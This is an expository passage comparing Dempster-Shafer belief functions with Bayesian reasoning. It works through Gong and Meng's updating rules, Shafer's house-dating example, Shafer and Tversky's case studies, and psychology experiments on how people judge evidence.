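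Gong and Meng compare Dempster's rule and the conditioning of every distribution with a third method, the Geometric rule, which Suppes and Zanotti proposed in 1977. Dempster's rule cuts each focal set down to the part consistent with the new information, while the Geometric rule keeps only the focal sets that are entirely consistent with it. When the guard names Carl, the Geometric rule drops Art's focal set, because that set also includes the answer "Bob", and gives Art a probability of dying of 0. It does the same if the guard names Bob, so Art could conclude that he was safe just by asking the guard.

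Whichever answer Art gets, Dempster's rule raises his number to 1/2 and the Geometric rule lowers it to 0. Gong and Meng call this sure loss, because a person who bets on these numbers before and after the news can be certain to lose money. They confirm that conditioning every distribution never causes sure loss. It also never causes contraction, in which the interval narrows whatever a person learns.

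They illustrate the differences with invented figures for a 2016 US presidential election poll on which candidate people support and which party they identify with. In the poll, 40 per cent answer both questions, 20 per cent only the first, 20 per cent only the second and 20 per cent neither. The answers are evenly split, so support for Clinton lies between 0.30 and 0.70. The table shows what happens to this interval when we learn a voter's party. The figures are the same for Democrats and Republicans.

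| Method | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the party | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Conditioning every distribution | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Geometric rule | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Two methods make us less certain whichever party we hear, and the third makes us more certain. Gong and Meng prove that this opposition holds for any question with two answers. If the Geometric rule widens an interval whatever the answer, Dempster's rule narrows it, and the reverse also holds.

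Besides causing dilation, conditioning every distribution has the drawback that it can't narrow an interval that starts out as 0 to 1, as we saw with the medical test. Dempster's rule can. In their *Rejoinder*, Gong and Meng judge this flaw no less serious than incoherence. None of the three methods both avoids sure loss and can learn when starting from ignorance, though these two demands seem modest.

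The philosopher Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, answers that the theory of lower previsions, which extends lower probabilities from events to gambles, avoids all these anomalies except dilation. Gong and Meng reply that Wheeler still prefers to condition every distribution, so the problem of starting from ignorance remains. Dilation makes an interval worse as an estimate, but if the interval's ends are the prices at which somebody will bet, a wider interval only means that they decline more bets.

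A person who conditions every distribution in a set but records only the new lower and upper bounds loses some information about the set. If they then learn a second fact, the result can depend on which fact came first. Shafer doesn't consider this a problem, because a protocol fixes the order in which a person can learn things.

Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters. Suppose Bob, having heard the guard name Carl, offers to swap fates with Art. Art's probability of dying is at most 1/2 and Bob's is at least 1/2, so Art can't gain by accepting, however the guard chooses. Gong and Meng make this point with a reversed story in which one prisoner goes free, so that Art should swap. That version is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and lets the contestant switch to the other closed door. Dempster's rule is less helpful here than the interval, because it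 gives Art and Bob 1/2 each. Art would then see no reason to refuse a swap that, with a fair guard, would double his risk.

### What each method has to know about the informant

Gong and Meng argue that each rule assumes an unstated protocol, and illustrate this with an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler whose strength relative to the boxer's is completely unknown. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a 1/2 probability of having won. Conditioning every distribution leaves that probability anywhere from 0 to 1 and widens the coin's probability of heads from 1/2 to the same interval.

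If the witness only saw both events and noticed that they matched, the second answer is better, because a match would mean heads if the boxer was certain to win and tails if the boxer had no chance. But if the witness means that the coin decided the fight, then the boxer's chance was 1/2 all along, and Dempster's rule is right. The report is the same in both cases and neither rule distinguishes them, so the person using the rule has to know which case applies.

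A Bayesian needs the most detailed knowledge, because they must know how probable each possible report is under each hypothesis. The answer then takes into account everything relevant, including how many guards have spoken. Pearl thinks that assuming any reasonable protocol is better than pretending that none exists. Someone who conditions a set of distributions needs the list of possible reports but doesn't have to specify how the informant chooses among them, and the resulting interval of probabilities shows how much the answer depends on that choice.

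A user of Dempster's rule doesn't have to quantify the informant's habits, but must judge that the informant's choice of what to say isn't systematically biased. In Shafer's coded messages, for example, the person who chooses the message must not know which codes are available, or she could choose a message that most of the codes would turn into a falsehood. Shafer asks Bayesians to make the same judgment when they have no protocol, as is usual with evidence that nobody anticipated. He admits that he can't define "no systematic bias" precisely. He writes that the only obvious way to do so is to specify a random mechanism that selects the information, which would amount to a protocol.

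## What each framework asks of the person supplying the numbers: one case worked both ways

Most of the examples so far came with figures, such as how often a test gives a wrong result or the equal chances of three prisoners dying. With ordinary evidence, somebody has to supply the figures, and some questions are much easier to answer than others. In *Two Theories of Probability*, a 1978 talk published in 1981, Shafer used both methods to assess which part of his Kansas house was older, and described his trouble with each step.

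### The house and the evidence

Apart from recent additions, the house had a west section with a concrete floor and an east section with an oak floor, with a partition between them. Shafer had five items of evidence:

1. The wall: the partition is probably the old outside wall of whichever section came first, because replacing that wall would have been a pointless expense.
2. The crack: the partition seems to rest on the concrete floor, since he could find no crack between the floor and the concrete under the partition.
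3. The footing: the supports under the oak floor look too slight for an outside wall.
4. The stubs: ends of lumber in the attic, directly above the partition, look like remnants of rafters for a roof that covered only the concrete section.
5. The neighbour: if the house began as a quarry office, an oak floor seems out of place.

To build a frame, Shafer asked which section came first, whether the partition rests on the concrete floor or on its own foundation, and whether it is the old outside wall. The answers can combine in eight ways, but he ruled one out as too fantastic to consider. If the oak section came first and its outside wall now rests on the concrete floor, someone must have jacked up the wall, removed its foundation and poured concrete beneath it.

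| Possibility | Older section | Partition rests on | Partition is the old outside wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concrete | Concrete floor | Yes |
| 2 | Concrete | Own foundation | Yes |
| 3 | Oak | Own foundation | Yes |
| 4 | Concrete | Concrete floor | No |
| 5 | Concrete | Own foundation | No |
| 6 | Oak | Concrete floor | No |
| 7 | Oak | Own foundation | No |

He used this frame for both analyses. The frame came from the evidence, because he had not thought of a separate foundation until he started looking.

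### Five degrees of support

For the belief functions, Shafer judged that each item of evidence supports one set of possibilities, and he asked how much belief that item would justify on its own.

| Evidence | Possibilities it supports | Degree of support |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 |
| Crack | 1, 4, 6 | 0.98 |
| Footing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 |
| Stubs | 1, 2, 4 | 0.8 |
| Neighbour | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.08 |

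He gave the footing only 0.5 because a skimping builder might have known better than he did what a slight footing can bear. He gave the stubs 0.8 because it had taken him a while to think of rafters, and he might have missed another explanation. For the neighbour, he multiplied the 0.2 he gave the story by 0.4 for the inference from a quarry office to a concrete floor.

The degree of belief that the concrete section came first is the probability that at least one of the two arguments proves it. The stubs alone prove it if Shafer has read them correctly, because the concrete section is older in possibilities 1, 2 and 4. The neighbour's story also proves it if the story and the inference are both sound. The probability that neither argument is sound is 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.184, so the degree of belief is 1 − 0.184 = 0.816.

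The other three items can still prove it together. If the crack evidence is sound, only possibilities 1, 4 and 6 remain, and the oak section is older only in possibility 6. Both the wall and the footing rule that one out. The three items therefore prove the claim if the crack evidence is sound and at least one of the other two is, which has probability 0.98 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.882. They fail with probability 0.118. This gives

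Bel(concrete first) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.92 × 0.118 = 0.978.

Possibility 1 belongs to all five sets, so no two items contradict each other and Dempster's rule discards nothing. For the same reason, no focal set lies inside "oak first", so its degree of belief is 0. The remaining 0.022 is uncommitted.

This result depends heavily on Shafer leaving out the possibility that somebody jacked up the wall. If we put it back and keep his five supports, the crack, the wall and the footing no longer prove anything about which section is older, because they are all compatible with it. Only the stubs and the neighbour are left, and the degree of belief falls to 1 − 0.184 = 0.816. To raise it again, Shafer would have to enter the absurdity of jacking up the wall as a further item of evidence. A support of 0.999 against that possibility would bring the degree of belief back to 0.978. A Bayesian can give this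 eighth possibility a tiny prior. A user of belief functions has to be careful either to exclude far-fetched possibilities or to record the evidence against them.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

For the Bayesian analysis, Shafer had to decide which evidence to use for the prior probabilities, and he chose the wall. In *Probability judgement*, a talk that returns to the house example, Shafer (2016) says he did so "faute de mieux", for want of anything better.

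He could not reuse his 0.8 as a probability, because that would have meant a 0.2 probability that somebody had replaced the wall, and he thought that happened much less often. He settled on 0.96 for the three possibilities in which the partition is the old outside wall and 0.04 for the other four. Having no better guide, he split each figure evenly, which gave 0.32 to each of the three and 0.01 to each of the four.

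Since two of the three likely possibilities have the concrete section first, these priors give "concrete first" a probability of 0.66, although he had started out neutral. "But what can I do?" he asks. He could have given possibility 3 a prior of 0.48 and possibilities 1 and 2 priors of 0.24 each, which would make "concrete first" exactly 0.5. That would have changed his final answer only from 0.9998 to 0.9997, so the awkward prior did no harm here, though it is a fair complaint about the method.

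He had more trouble with the likelihood ratios. He judged that he was 100 times more likely to find no crack if the partition rests on the concrete floor than if it doesn't. But he doubted that he was really answering this question, because he had looked at a narrow spot between rugs, with glue and debris in the way, and didn't know how this had affected him. He felt that 100 was more a judgement of how strong the evidence was.

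He called the question about the footing "convoluted and beside the point". He thought he would probably find the footing inadequate if it had never held up an outside wall, and probably not if it had, so the ratio ought to be large. But he considered this weak evidence, because he knew little about footings. He chose a ratio of 2, which seemed odd to him.

He could not be as cautious about the stubs as before. He saw no way to turn "something I have not thought of" into a substantial probability that such stubs would be there without having been rafters, so he chose a likelihood ratio of 100. For the neighbour, he had to judge how much more likely such hesitant testimony would be if the concrete section came first. He said this "seems silly to me" and chose 1.5.

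The table shows the relative likelihood of each item under each possibility. To get the posterior probabilities, we multiply across each row and rescale the products to sum to one.

| Possibility | Prior | Crack | Footing | Stubs | Neighbour | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.9602 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.0096 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.00006 |
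| 4 | 0.01 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.0300 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.000003 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The four possibilities with the concrete section first add up to 0.9998, or odds of about 6,000 to 1.

A Bayesian could answer some of these complaints. The question about the footing is less odd than Shafer makes it sound. Someone who doesn't know what an adequate footing looks like will often think an adequate one is too slight, so his ignorance does raise the probability of getting that impression from a footing that once held up a wall. A low ratio is the right way to represent this.

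### Where the gap comes from

The Bayesian analysis gives a probability of about 0.0002 that the oak section came first. The belief-function analysis leaves 0.022 uncommitted, more than a hundred times as much. Shafer says the difference arises mainly because he was less conservative about two of the items in the Bayesian analysis.

We can test this with a calculation he did not make. A degree of support s has the same effect on the odds as a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − s), so his supports for the crack, the footing, the stubs and the neighbour correspond to ratios of 50, 2, 5 and 1.09. The table shows the result of replacing his own ratios with these, and then of also using his 0.8 for the wall instead of 0.96.

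| Analysis | Concrete first | Oak first | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafer's priors and ratios | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| His priors, ratios matched to his supports | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0 |
| The same ratios, with 0.8 and 0.2 as the prior split | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Belief functions | 0.978 | 0 | 0.022 |

The two methods nearly agree when their inputs match, so most of the gap comes from Shafer judging the same evidence differently when he faced a different question. The stubs have the largest effect. Lowering their ratio alone from 100 to 5 raises the probability of "oak first" from 0.0002 to 0.003.

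His two sets of figures don't have to contradict each other. The model we used for Fred's report of ice can connect them. Suppose an argument is sound with probability s, and an unsound argument would have looked just as convincing with probability q, whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio is then

1 + s / [(1 − s)q].

For each item, we can work out the q that makes Shafer's support and his ratio agree.

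| Evidence | Support | Ratio if q = 1 | Ratio Shafer chose | q that reconciles them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 0.98 | 50 | 100 | 0.49 |
| Footing | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stubs | 0.8 | 5 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Neighbour | 0.08 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

On this reading, Shafer thought there was a 0.2 probability that his theory about the rafters was unsound, and that if it was, there was only about a 4 per cent chance of finding such stubs in exactly that place. The Bayesian method has the advantage here of eliciting the second judgement, which the belief-function analysis had no way to include.

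However, the 0.2 covered explanations that Shafer had not thought of, and nobody can say how probable the stubs would be under an explanation they haven't imagined. The ratio of 100 is reasonable only if his failure to think of an alternative is good evidence that there is none. He had looked in one attic and had little experience of old houses, so a builder would probably have been more justified in relying on that ratio.

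A Bayesian can also object that Shafer's supports are no clearer than the ratios. The 0.8 for the wall isn't a frequency, since Shafer thought people replace such walls in far fewer than a fifth of cases. He tried to explain the 0.98 for the crack by saying that at least 98 per cent of "such perceptions" must be right, but he called this a strained metaphor, because the class of such perceptions exists only in words, and ended by calling the number simply a probability judgement. So neither 0.98 nor 100 can be checked. Shafer's case for his method is that he found its questions more natural, and he allows that the awkwardness of the other analysis may be "more the fault of the artist than of the Bayesian art".

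### What each analyst has to supply

Both analyses took about the same number of figures. The main difference is in what each figure is about.

| | Belief functions | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Seven possibilities | The same seven |
| Starting point | None needed | A prior for each possibility: one judgement (0.96) and two even splits |
| For each item | The set it supports, and how strongly | How probable the item is under each possibility, relative to the others |
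| Absence of evidence | Mass on the whole frame | A probability for every possibility regardless |
| Combining | Items independent of one another | Items independent given each possibility |

Each item in Shafer's case divides the frame into two groups, so one ratio per item is enough. In general, with seven possibilities, a Bayesian may need six ratios per item, and someone using belief functions may need several focal sets.

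The analysts also treat the items of evidence differently. With belief functions, all five have the same role, but a Bayesian has to treat some of the evidence as background for the prior and the rest as new. Shafer calls this choice a delicate part of the Bayesian art. In his *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he adds that the distinction isn't given by nature, and that Bayesians look for evidence for their priors after they already have the "new" evidence.

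### Evidence that nobody foresaw

In the textbook version of the Bayesian theory, a person starts with probabilities for everything they might learn and then conditions on what they do learn. Shafer objects that this rarely happens. He went up to the attic to see whether he could remove the partition, before he realised that the two sections might differ in age. He saw the stubs and only later worked out what they were. He went under the oak floor to deal with the plumbing, and he chatted with his neighbour with no idea what he would hear. He had no earlier probabilities for any of this evidence, so he could not condition on it.

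The textbook version fits the 1968 search for the lost submarine Scorpion, because the searchers knew before each search what they might learn. *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment* (1985), by Shafer and the psychologist Amos Tversky, describes how naval experts drew up nine scenarios for the disaster and used them to give each of about 400 cells of sea floor a probability of holding the wreck. The experts also judged in advance how likely their cameras and sonar were to detect it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cell has a probability of 0.05 and the equipment would detect the wreck there with probability 0.8. If the searchers find nothing, the cell's probability falls to 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.96, or about 0.01, and they move on to a more promising one. The experts' actual estimate of the chance of detection turned out to be too optimistic.

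Most of the Bayesians Shafer discussed the issue with thought that unforeseen evidence was no threat to their theory. They told him to imagine someone with his experience who had been wise or lucky enough to foresee that exactly this evidence might arise, work out what probabilities that person would have had, and then condition them on the evidence.

Shafer is willing to use his imagination in this way, but he gives two reasons for doubting the result. The usual arguments that a rational person must condition concern bets placed before the evidence arrives, so they don't apply to somebody who thinks of the evidence only after seeing it. A person may also be unable to answer the questions, and then imagining them doesn't help. He concludes that Bayes' theorem has "no more a priori justification than Dempster's rule" as a way of weighing evidence, and that both must be judged by how well they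 work in practice.

The Bayesians' reply is still a good defence of their practice. Shafer also built his analysis in hindsight, choosing the frame, the sets and the supports after he had seen everything. If hindsight is acceptable there, it should be acceptable for likelihood ratios too. Bayesians have to give up only the claim that rationality requires their method for evidence of this kind.

In hindsight, a person can also condition on evidence that was not the latest to arrive. Shafer and Tversky imagine that Maevius has been murdered and that the suspect is Gracchus, who needed the money he would gain. Leaving out the fact of the murder, they put the probability that Gracchus murdered Maevius at 0.038 and the probability that somebody else did at 0.0008. Conditioning on the murder raises the probability that Gracchus did it to 0.98. Yet investigators would have learned of the murder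 first, and would have looked into Gracchus's motives only because of it.

### How specific is the evidence?

We saw that the probability of the neighbour's story shrinks as we add detail to it. Shafer adds that people usually can't say how much detail their evidence contains. Under the oak floor, he could have noted the number of blocks, their sizes and the distances between them. But he did not know how much of this he had taken in, or which details had made him think the footing was too slight.

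One remedy is to describe the evidence in writing and use the probability of that description. Shafer calls this a trap, because the description may leave out whatever influenced him. He could say that the neighbour's testimony deserved 0.2, but he couldn't list the facts about the man's behaviour behind this figure.

Bayesians can again reply that they need only ratios. In an invented example, the footing would look too slight with probability 0.6 if it never held up an outside wall and 0.3 if it did, a ratio of 2. Adding that there were nine blocks, which is true of one crawl space in twenty in either case, lowers the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.015 but leaves the ratio at 2.

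The ratio stays the same only for details that have no bearing on the question. If wide gaps between blocks are twice as common under floors that never carried an outside wall, including the gaps raises the ratio to 4. Someone who can't say whether they noticed the gaps doesn't know which ratio they are judging. The problem is therefore much smaller for ratios than for the probability of the evidence. It also affects degrees of support, which likewise depend on what the person noticed.

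### Judging that items are independent

Shafer argues that calling items of evidence "independent" requires the same judgement in both theories. In the house case, a Bayesian can't treat the items as independent if the only hypotheses are "concrete first" and "oak first".

If we average Shafer's likelihoods within each of these two hypotheses, the footing alone multiplies the odds on "concrete first" by only 1.03, because it counts against possibilities 6 and 7, which have little prior probability, but not against possibility 3. Once the crack evidence has made possibility 3 improbable, most of the remaining probability of "oak first" is on possibility 6, and the footing multiplies the odds by 1.6. Multiplying the separate ratios would miss this increase.

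Belief functions show the same interaction. The crack and the footing each give "concrete first" a degree of belief of 0 alone, but together they give it 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. As with the burglar and the stool, the frame has to represent this interaction. Shafer is right that Bayesians have no separate test for the interaction when they invent their probabilities after the fact.

A Bayesian can also judge partial dependence directly. Shafer concedes that this may make the Bayesian method more powerful, but he says he has not seen a convincing example. Such an example would need items of evidence that are too complex to judge together and that no small change to the frame can separate, but for which the conditional ratio still makes sense. The two neighbours who heard about a road closure from the same postman don't qualify, because we can separate their reports by adding the postman to the frame.

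Two sisters who grew up hearing the same family stories might be a better example. Nobody could list everything that makes them agree, but we might judge that when one tells a story, the other will repeat it nine times in ten if it is true and half the time if it is false. The second sister's testimony then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. The judgement is rough, but it is easier than finding independent sources behind the sisters' memories.

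### Languages and designs

Shafer and Tversky give a more general account of these choices. They compare weighing evidence to an experiment carried out in the mind, whose design affects the quality of the result. To estimate how many eggs the United States produces each day, we could guess the number of chickens and how many eggs each one lays. Or we could guess the number of people and how many eggs each one eats, then add something for waste and exports. Most of us will do better with the second approach, because we know more about people than about chickens.

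Shafer and Tversky describe the Bayesian theory and the theory of belief functions as two languages for judging evidence, each with its own canonical examples and its own rules for combining numbers. In the language of belief functions, Shafer's 0.8 for the stubs means that the stubs are about as convincing as Fred's report of ice. They don't think either language is right for all people and all problems.

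In one of their examples, Curt is 1,000 yards into a 1,650-yard swimming race and about half a minute ahead of his usual pace. His only rival, Cowan, is half a lap behind. A spectator who has followed Curt's team for several seasons judges how each swimmer will do in the rest of the race, and how likely Curt is to win in each case.

| | Cowan can speed up, 0.10 | Cowan can only keep his pace, 0.70 | Cowan can't keep his pace, 0.20 |
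|---|---|---|---|
| Curt keeps his pace, 0.85 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Curt slows by less than 3%, 0.03 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Curt slows by 3% or more, 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Curt collapses near the end, 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If we weight each cell by the probabilities of its row and column, Curt wins with probability 0.88. Shafer and Tversky are comfortable with the figures for each swimmer, which draw on Curt's record and on how other swimmers in the league tend to finish, but they consider some of the figures inside the table pure speculation.

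Their belief-function analysis leaves out most of this speculation. It uses the same figures for the two swimmers but counts only the combinations that settle the race. Curt is certain to win if Cowan can't speed up and Curt slows by less than 3 per cent or not at all, so the degree of belief that Curt will win is 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792. Cowan is certain to win if Curt slows by more and Cowan at least keeps his pace, so the degree of belief that Cowan will win is 0.07 × 0.80 = 0.056. The other 0.152 is uncommitted. The Bayesian analysis uses the guesses inside the table to divide this 0.152 into 0.084 for Curt and 0.068 for Cowan.

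The difference is small, and a spectator who wants a forecast has little reason to prefer 0.792. It is reasonable to guess that Curt has an even chance if both swimmers are at their best, even with little evidence for it. The belief-function result is more useful as a record of how much of the forecast depends on such guesses.

Guesses matter more in another of their examples, about fossil skulls from East Turkana in Kenya. The palaeontologists Alan Walker and Richard Leakey had sorted the skulls into three types and considered whether they came from one, two or three species. A theoretical argument supported a single species, but the types differ greatly, and two of them are missing from Asian sites where the third is common.

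Shafer and Tversky give the single-species hypothesis a prior of 0.75. They then have to divide the remaining 0.25 among three ways of having two species and one way of having three. They could give the four hypotheses equal shares, or give half to "two species" and half to "three species". They compromise and get a posterior of 0.80 for three species. If we redo the calculation, equal shares give 0.67 and the half-and-half division gives 0.86.

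With belief functions, the uncommitted 0.25 can stay on the whole frame. This gives a degree of belief of 0.50 in three species and puts nearly all the rest on the pair of hypotheses that there are three species or that there are two, one of which has males and females that look very different. Both methods give this pair 0.9992. The authors consider the belief-function argument stronger because it needs slightly more modest assumptions. That seems right here, because the Bayesian answer varies by almost 0.2 with an arbitrary choice about the prior.

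The Bayesian division of evidence into old and new can be an advantage, however. Shafer and Tversky (1983), in *Weighing Evidence*, an earlier version of the same paper, repeat a story about a company that expected strong demand for a new product. A test in a sample market came out slightly unfavourable, and the company decided that demand would be low, although earlier tests of this kind had been poor guides. In a Bayesian analysis, the company would have to state its expectations without the test, then judge how much more probable a slightly bad result is if demand is low than if it is high. If it is twice as probable, a prior probability of 0.8 for high demand falls only to 0.67. With belief functions, the company would also have to assess the test on its own, as one item of evidence giving a modest degree of support. Either way, it would have to judge how reliable the test is before drawing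 a conclusion from it.

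## Experiments on how people judge evidence

Shafer found the belief-function questions about his house more natural to answer, but he was one person and had invented the method. Psychologists have put both kinds of question to larger groups. The simplest check on the answers is to add them up. If several claims cover every possibility and only one can be true, their probabilities must sum to exactly one. Their degrees of belief may sum to less than one, because mass can stay on sets of several possibilities, and their plausibilities may sum to more.

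Psychologists call judgements subadditive when the numbers people assign to the parts of a claim add up to more than the number they assign to the whole, and superadditive when they add up to less. A few older papers, such as Einhorn and Hogarth's *Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Probabilistic Inference* (1983), use the two words the other way round.

### Support theory

When people estimate the probabilities of three or more rival claims, the estimates often add up to well over one. With only two claims, they usually add up to about one. Tversky and his fellow psychologist Koehler proposed an explanation of both patterns in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description brings some amount of support to mind, written s, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

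P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The answers for two descriptions sum to one because they have the same denominator. With three or more descriptions, the total can exceed one, because a vague description tends to bring less to mind than a list of the cases it covers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Ann, Bob and Cal each have a support of 4 in the case of the missing money. People give "somebody other than Ann" a support of only 6, although Bob and Cal, named separately, would have a total of 8. Ann's judged probability is then 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. Bob and Cal also get 0.4 each, so the three probabilities add up to 1.2. If we instead ask people to judge Ann against "Bob or Cal", her probability drops to 4 / (4 + 8), or about 0.33. Replacing a vague description with a list in this way is called unpacking.

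The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that unpacking a claim raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it. For example, people thought a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more probable than a death from "natural causes". Perhaps they took the list as a hint that the experimenters considered those causes important. To test this, Tversky and Koehler chose each person's question by the last digit of their phone number. Somebody whose number ended in 3, for instance, estimated what percentage of couples have three children. A question chosen this way gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%. The excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities.

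Experienced people show the effect too. In one experiment, 32 men with experience planning searches assigned probabilities in a fictional missing-person case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who began with scenarios inside it. In a real search, the order in which a planner considered the scenarios could determine where people looked.

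| | Sum for two rival claims | Sum for three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of belief | 1 or less | 1 or less |
| Plausibility | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Typical estimates | about 1 | often well over 1 |

Neither framework fits the last row. Plausibility comes closest because it allows sums above one for three or more claims, but it also allows them for two claims, where people's judgments usually add up to about one. The effect of unpacking is a more basic mismatch. "Natural causes" and the list that ends in "other natural causes" describe the same set of possibilities, so probability, degree of belief and plausibility must each give them the same number.

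Support theory also conflicts with some experimental results. Its equation implies that the odds between two rivals depend only on how much support each has. If people judge one cyclist twice as likely as a second to win a race between them, and the second three times as likely as a third, they should judge the first six times as likely as the third. In *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments*, which used simulated bicycle races, participants systematically violated predictions of this kind.

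The equation also can't produce sums below one, which Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found under certain conditions in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. They attribute sums above and below one partly to differences in the supporting evidence that people call to mind. Later experiments found sums above and below one even for two claims, and a revised equation that treats a claim and its alternative differently predicted the estimates better.

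Einhorn and Hogarth had already suggested why the numbers people give to two competing claims might not sum to one. In their example, two witnesses to a bank robbery say the robber had blond hair and one says brown. A detective starts from the proportion of reports, two thirds for blond, then adjusts it by imagining what other reports there might have been. The adjustment depends on how far the detective trusts such witnesses. If the adjustments for blond and brown don't cancel out, the two answers won't sum to one. This model predicted people's judgements quite well in three experiments.

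### When both sides look strong

Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, suspected that the percentage scale makes people's estimates for two alternatives sum to 100 per cent. Someone who gives one of two candidates 30 per cent can see that this leaves 70 for the other, and will adjust the first figure if 70 looks too high.

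To test this, Windschitl gave 440 psychology students four short stories. In one, two candidates remained for a political award. Some students read a version in which both looked like strong contenders, and others read one in which neither did. Some answered in percentages, while others chose among 11 phrases from "impossible" to "certain", which Windschitl scored from 0 to 10. The table shows the average total across the rival claims in each story.

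| Story | Rival claims | Percentages, weak evidence | Percentages, strong evidence | Phrases, weak evidence | Phrases, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political award | 2 | 99 | 105 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Profession | 2 | 100 | 105 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Senate race | 3 | 115 | 126 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| Four suspects | 4 | 132 | 132 | 19.4 | 21.5 |

A score of 10.3 for the phrases doesn't mean 103 per cent, so only the change from weak to strong evidence is informative. If people who became more certain of one candidate always became correspondingly less certain of the other, the totals would not change. The phrase totals rose in all four stories, and in three of them the evidence affected the phrases more than the percentages.

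Windschitl concludes that percentages hide how people feel about two rival claims. But students who rated the claims in words may have been answering a different question. A student who calls both candidates "quite likely" may mean that both are good candidates, not that both will probably win. A second experiment makes the result harder to dismiss, because students showed the same pattern when making choices, and asking them for percentages beforehand moved their choices towards what the percentage scale requires. So asking for a probability seems to change people's judgement as well as record it, which fits Shafer's view that people construct their numbers when asked for them.

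People whose probability estimates don't sum to one aren't necessarily thinking in Shafer's degrees of belief. Windschitl describes an experiment by McKenzie in which participants learned the symptoms of two invented diseases, zimosis and puneria. One group learned to tell the diseases apart. The other learned about each disease separately, including which symptoms pointed to it and which did not. Both groups then estimated the probability of each disease for patients who had exactly one of the two. The first group's estimates summed to roughly one. The second group's tended to sum to more than one when the symptoms fitted both diseases and less than one when they fitted neither.

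Shafer's degrees of belief in mutually exclusive hypotheses can sum to less than 1 but not to more. The second group seems to have assessed the evidence for each disease without weighing it against the evidence for the other. If the symptoms support each disease to degree 0.8, the two figures sum to 1.6. Dempster's rule combines them into a degree of belief of 0.44 for each disease and leaves 0.11 uncommitted. On this reading, the participants' answers resemble the inputs to Dempster's rule rather than its results.

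### Judging one item on its own

To apply either theory, people must assess one item of evidence while ignoring the rest. Briggs and Krantz (1992), in *Judging the strength of designated evidence*, tested whether they can. Participants read short stories with one or two items of evidence for each of two logically independent hypotheses, and judged how strongly designated items supported a hypothesis. Different groups saw the same designated items with different other evidence.

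The participants clearly separated the designated evidence from the rest. In the second experiment, their judgements stayed the same whether the surrounding evidence supported the hypothesis or contradicted it. This is encouraging both for Shafer's method, in which a person judges how much belief each item would justify alone, and for Bayesians who want a likelihood ratio for each item. But Briggs and Krantz asked about strength, and the ratio might be harder to judge.

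Some participants also committed the conjunction fallacy, rating the evidence for "A and B" as stronger than the evidence for A alone. This is a mistake under both theories. Any evidence that proves both claims also proves A, so Bel(A and B) can never exceed Bel(A), just as P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). A simple instruction made the mistake much less common.

Asking people how strongly evidence supports a claim doesn't presuppose Shafer's theory. Their answers could also be evidence about a Bayesian quantity, since Bayesians have proposed several measures of how far evidence raises the credibility of a hypothesis. In *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) defend a new measure, partly by comparing it with its rivals in an experiment.

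### Training people to state masses

Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, taught people what masses mean and asked them to assess evidence in an invented legal case. The participants could use the format, but only 59 per cent of their responses to single items of evidence assigned belief to the possibilities the evidence supported. Golden then improved the training, which raised the figure to 92 and 96 per cent in two further studies.

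*The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* (Curley, 2007) reports the fullest results. In the experiment, 66 graduate students, none of them in law, assessed evidence about the murder of an executive, a case with seven suspects. Each item of evidence came with a list of the suspects it implicated. For example, one item was that the victim had recently fired suspects A, B and E. The students first chose which sets of suspects deserved belief, then divided one unit of belief among those sets. They did this for 18 single items, 4 pairs and 17 groups of three, without any instruction on how to combine evidence.

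In 95 per cent of responses to single items of evidence, the students assigned belief only to the implicated suspects as a group, to the whole frame, or to both. They did not split a group's share among its members, and nobody consistently gave the remainder to the suspects whom the evidence left out. However, the lists made the right set easy to find, and the students had just seen seven worked examples. The result shows that people can learn the format quickly, but not that they would choose it untaught or could pick out the right set from evidence as messy as that in Shafer's attic example.

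The students disagreed much more about the numbers. On average, they gave a blood type match 0.83, the lack of an alibi 0.52, and a missing baseball, when the suspect was a baseball fan, 0.21. The standard deviation for the lack of an alibi was 0.32, so two students one standard deviation below and above the average would give it 0.20 and 0.84, which correspond to likelihood ratios of 1.25 and about 6.

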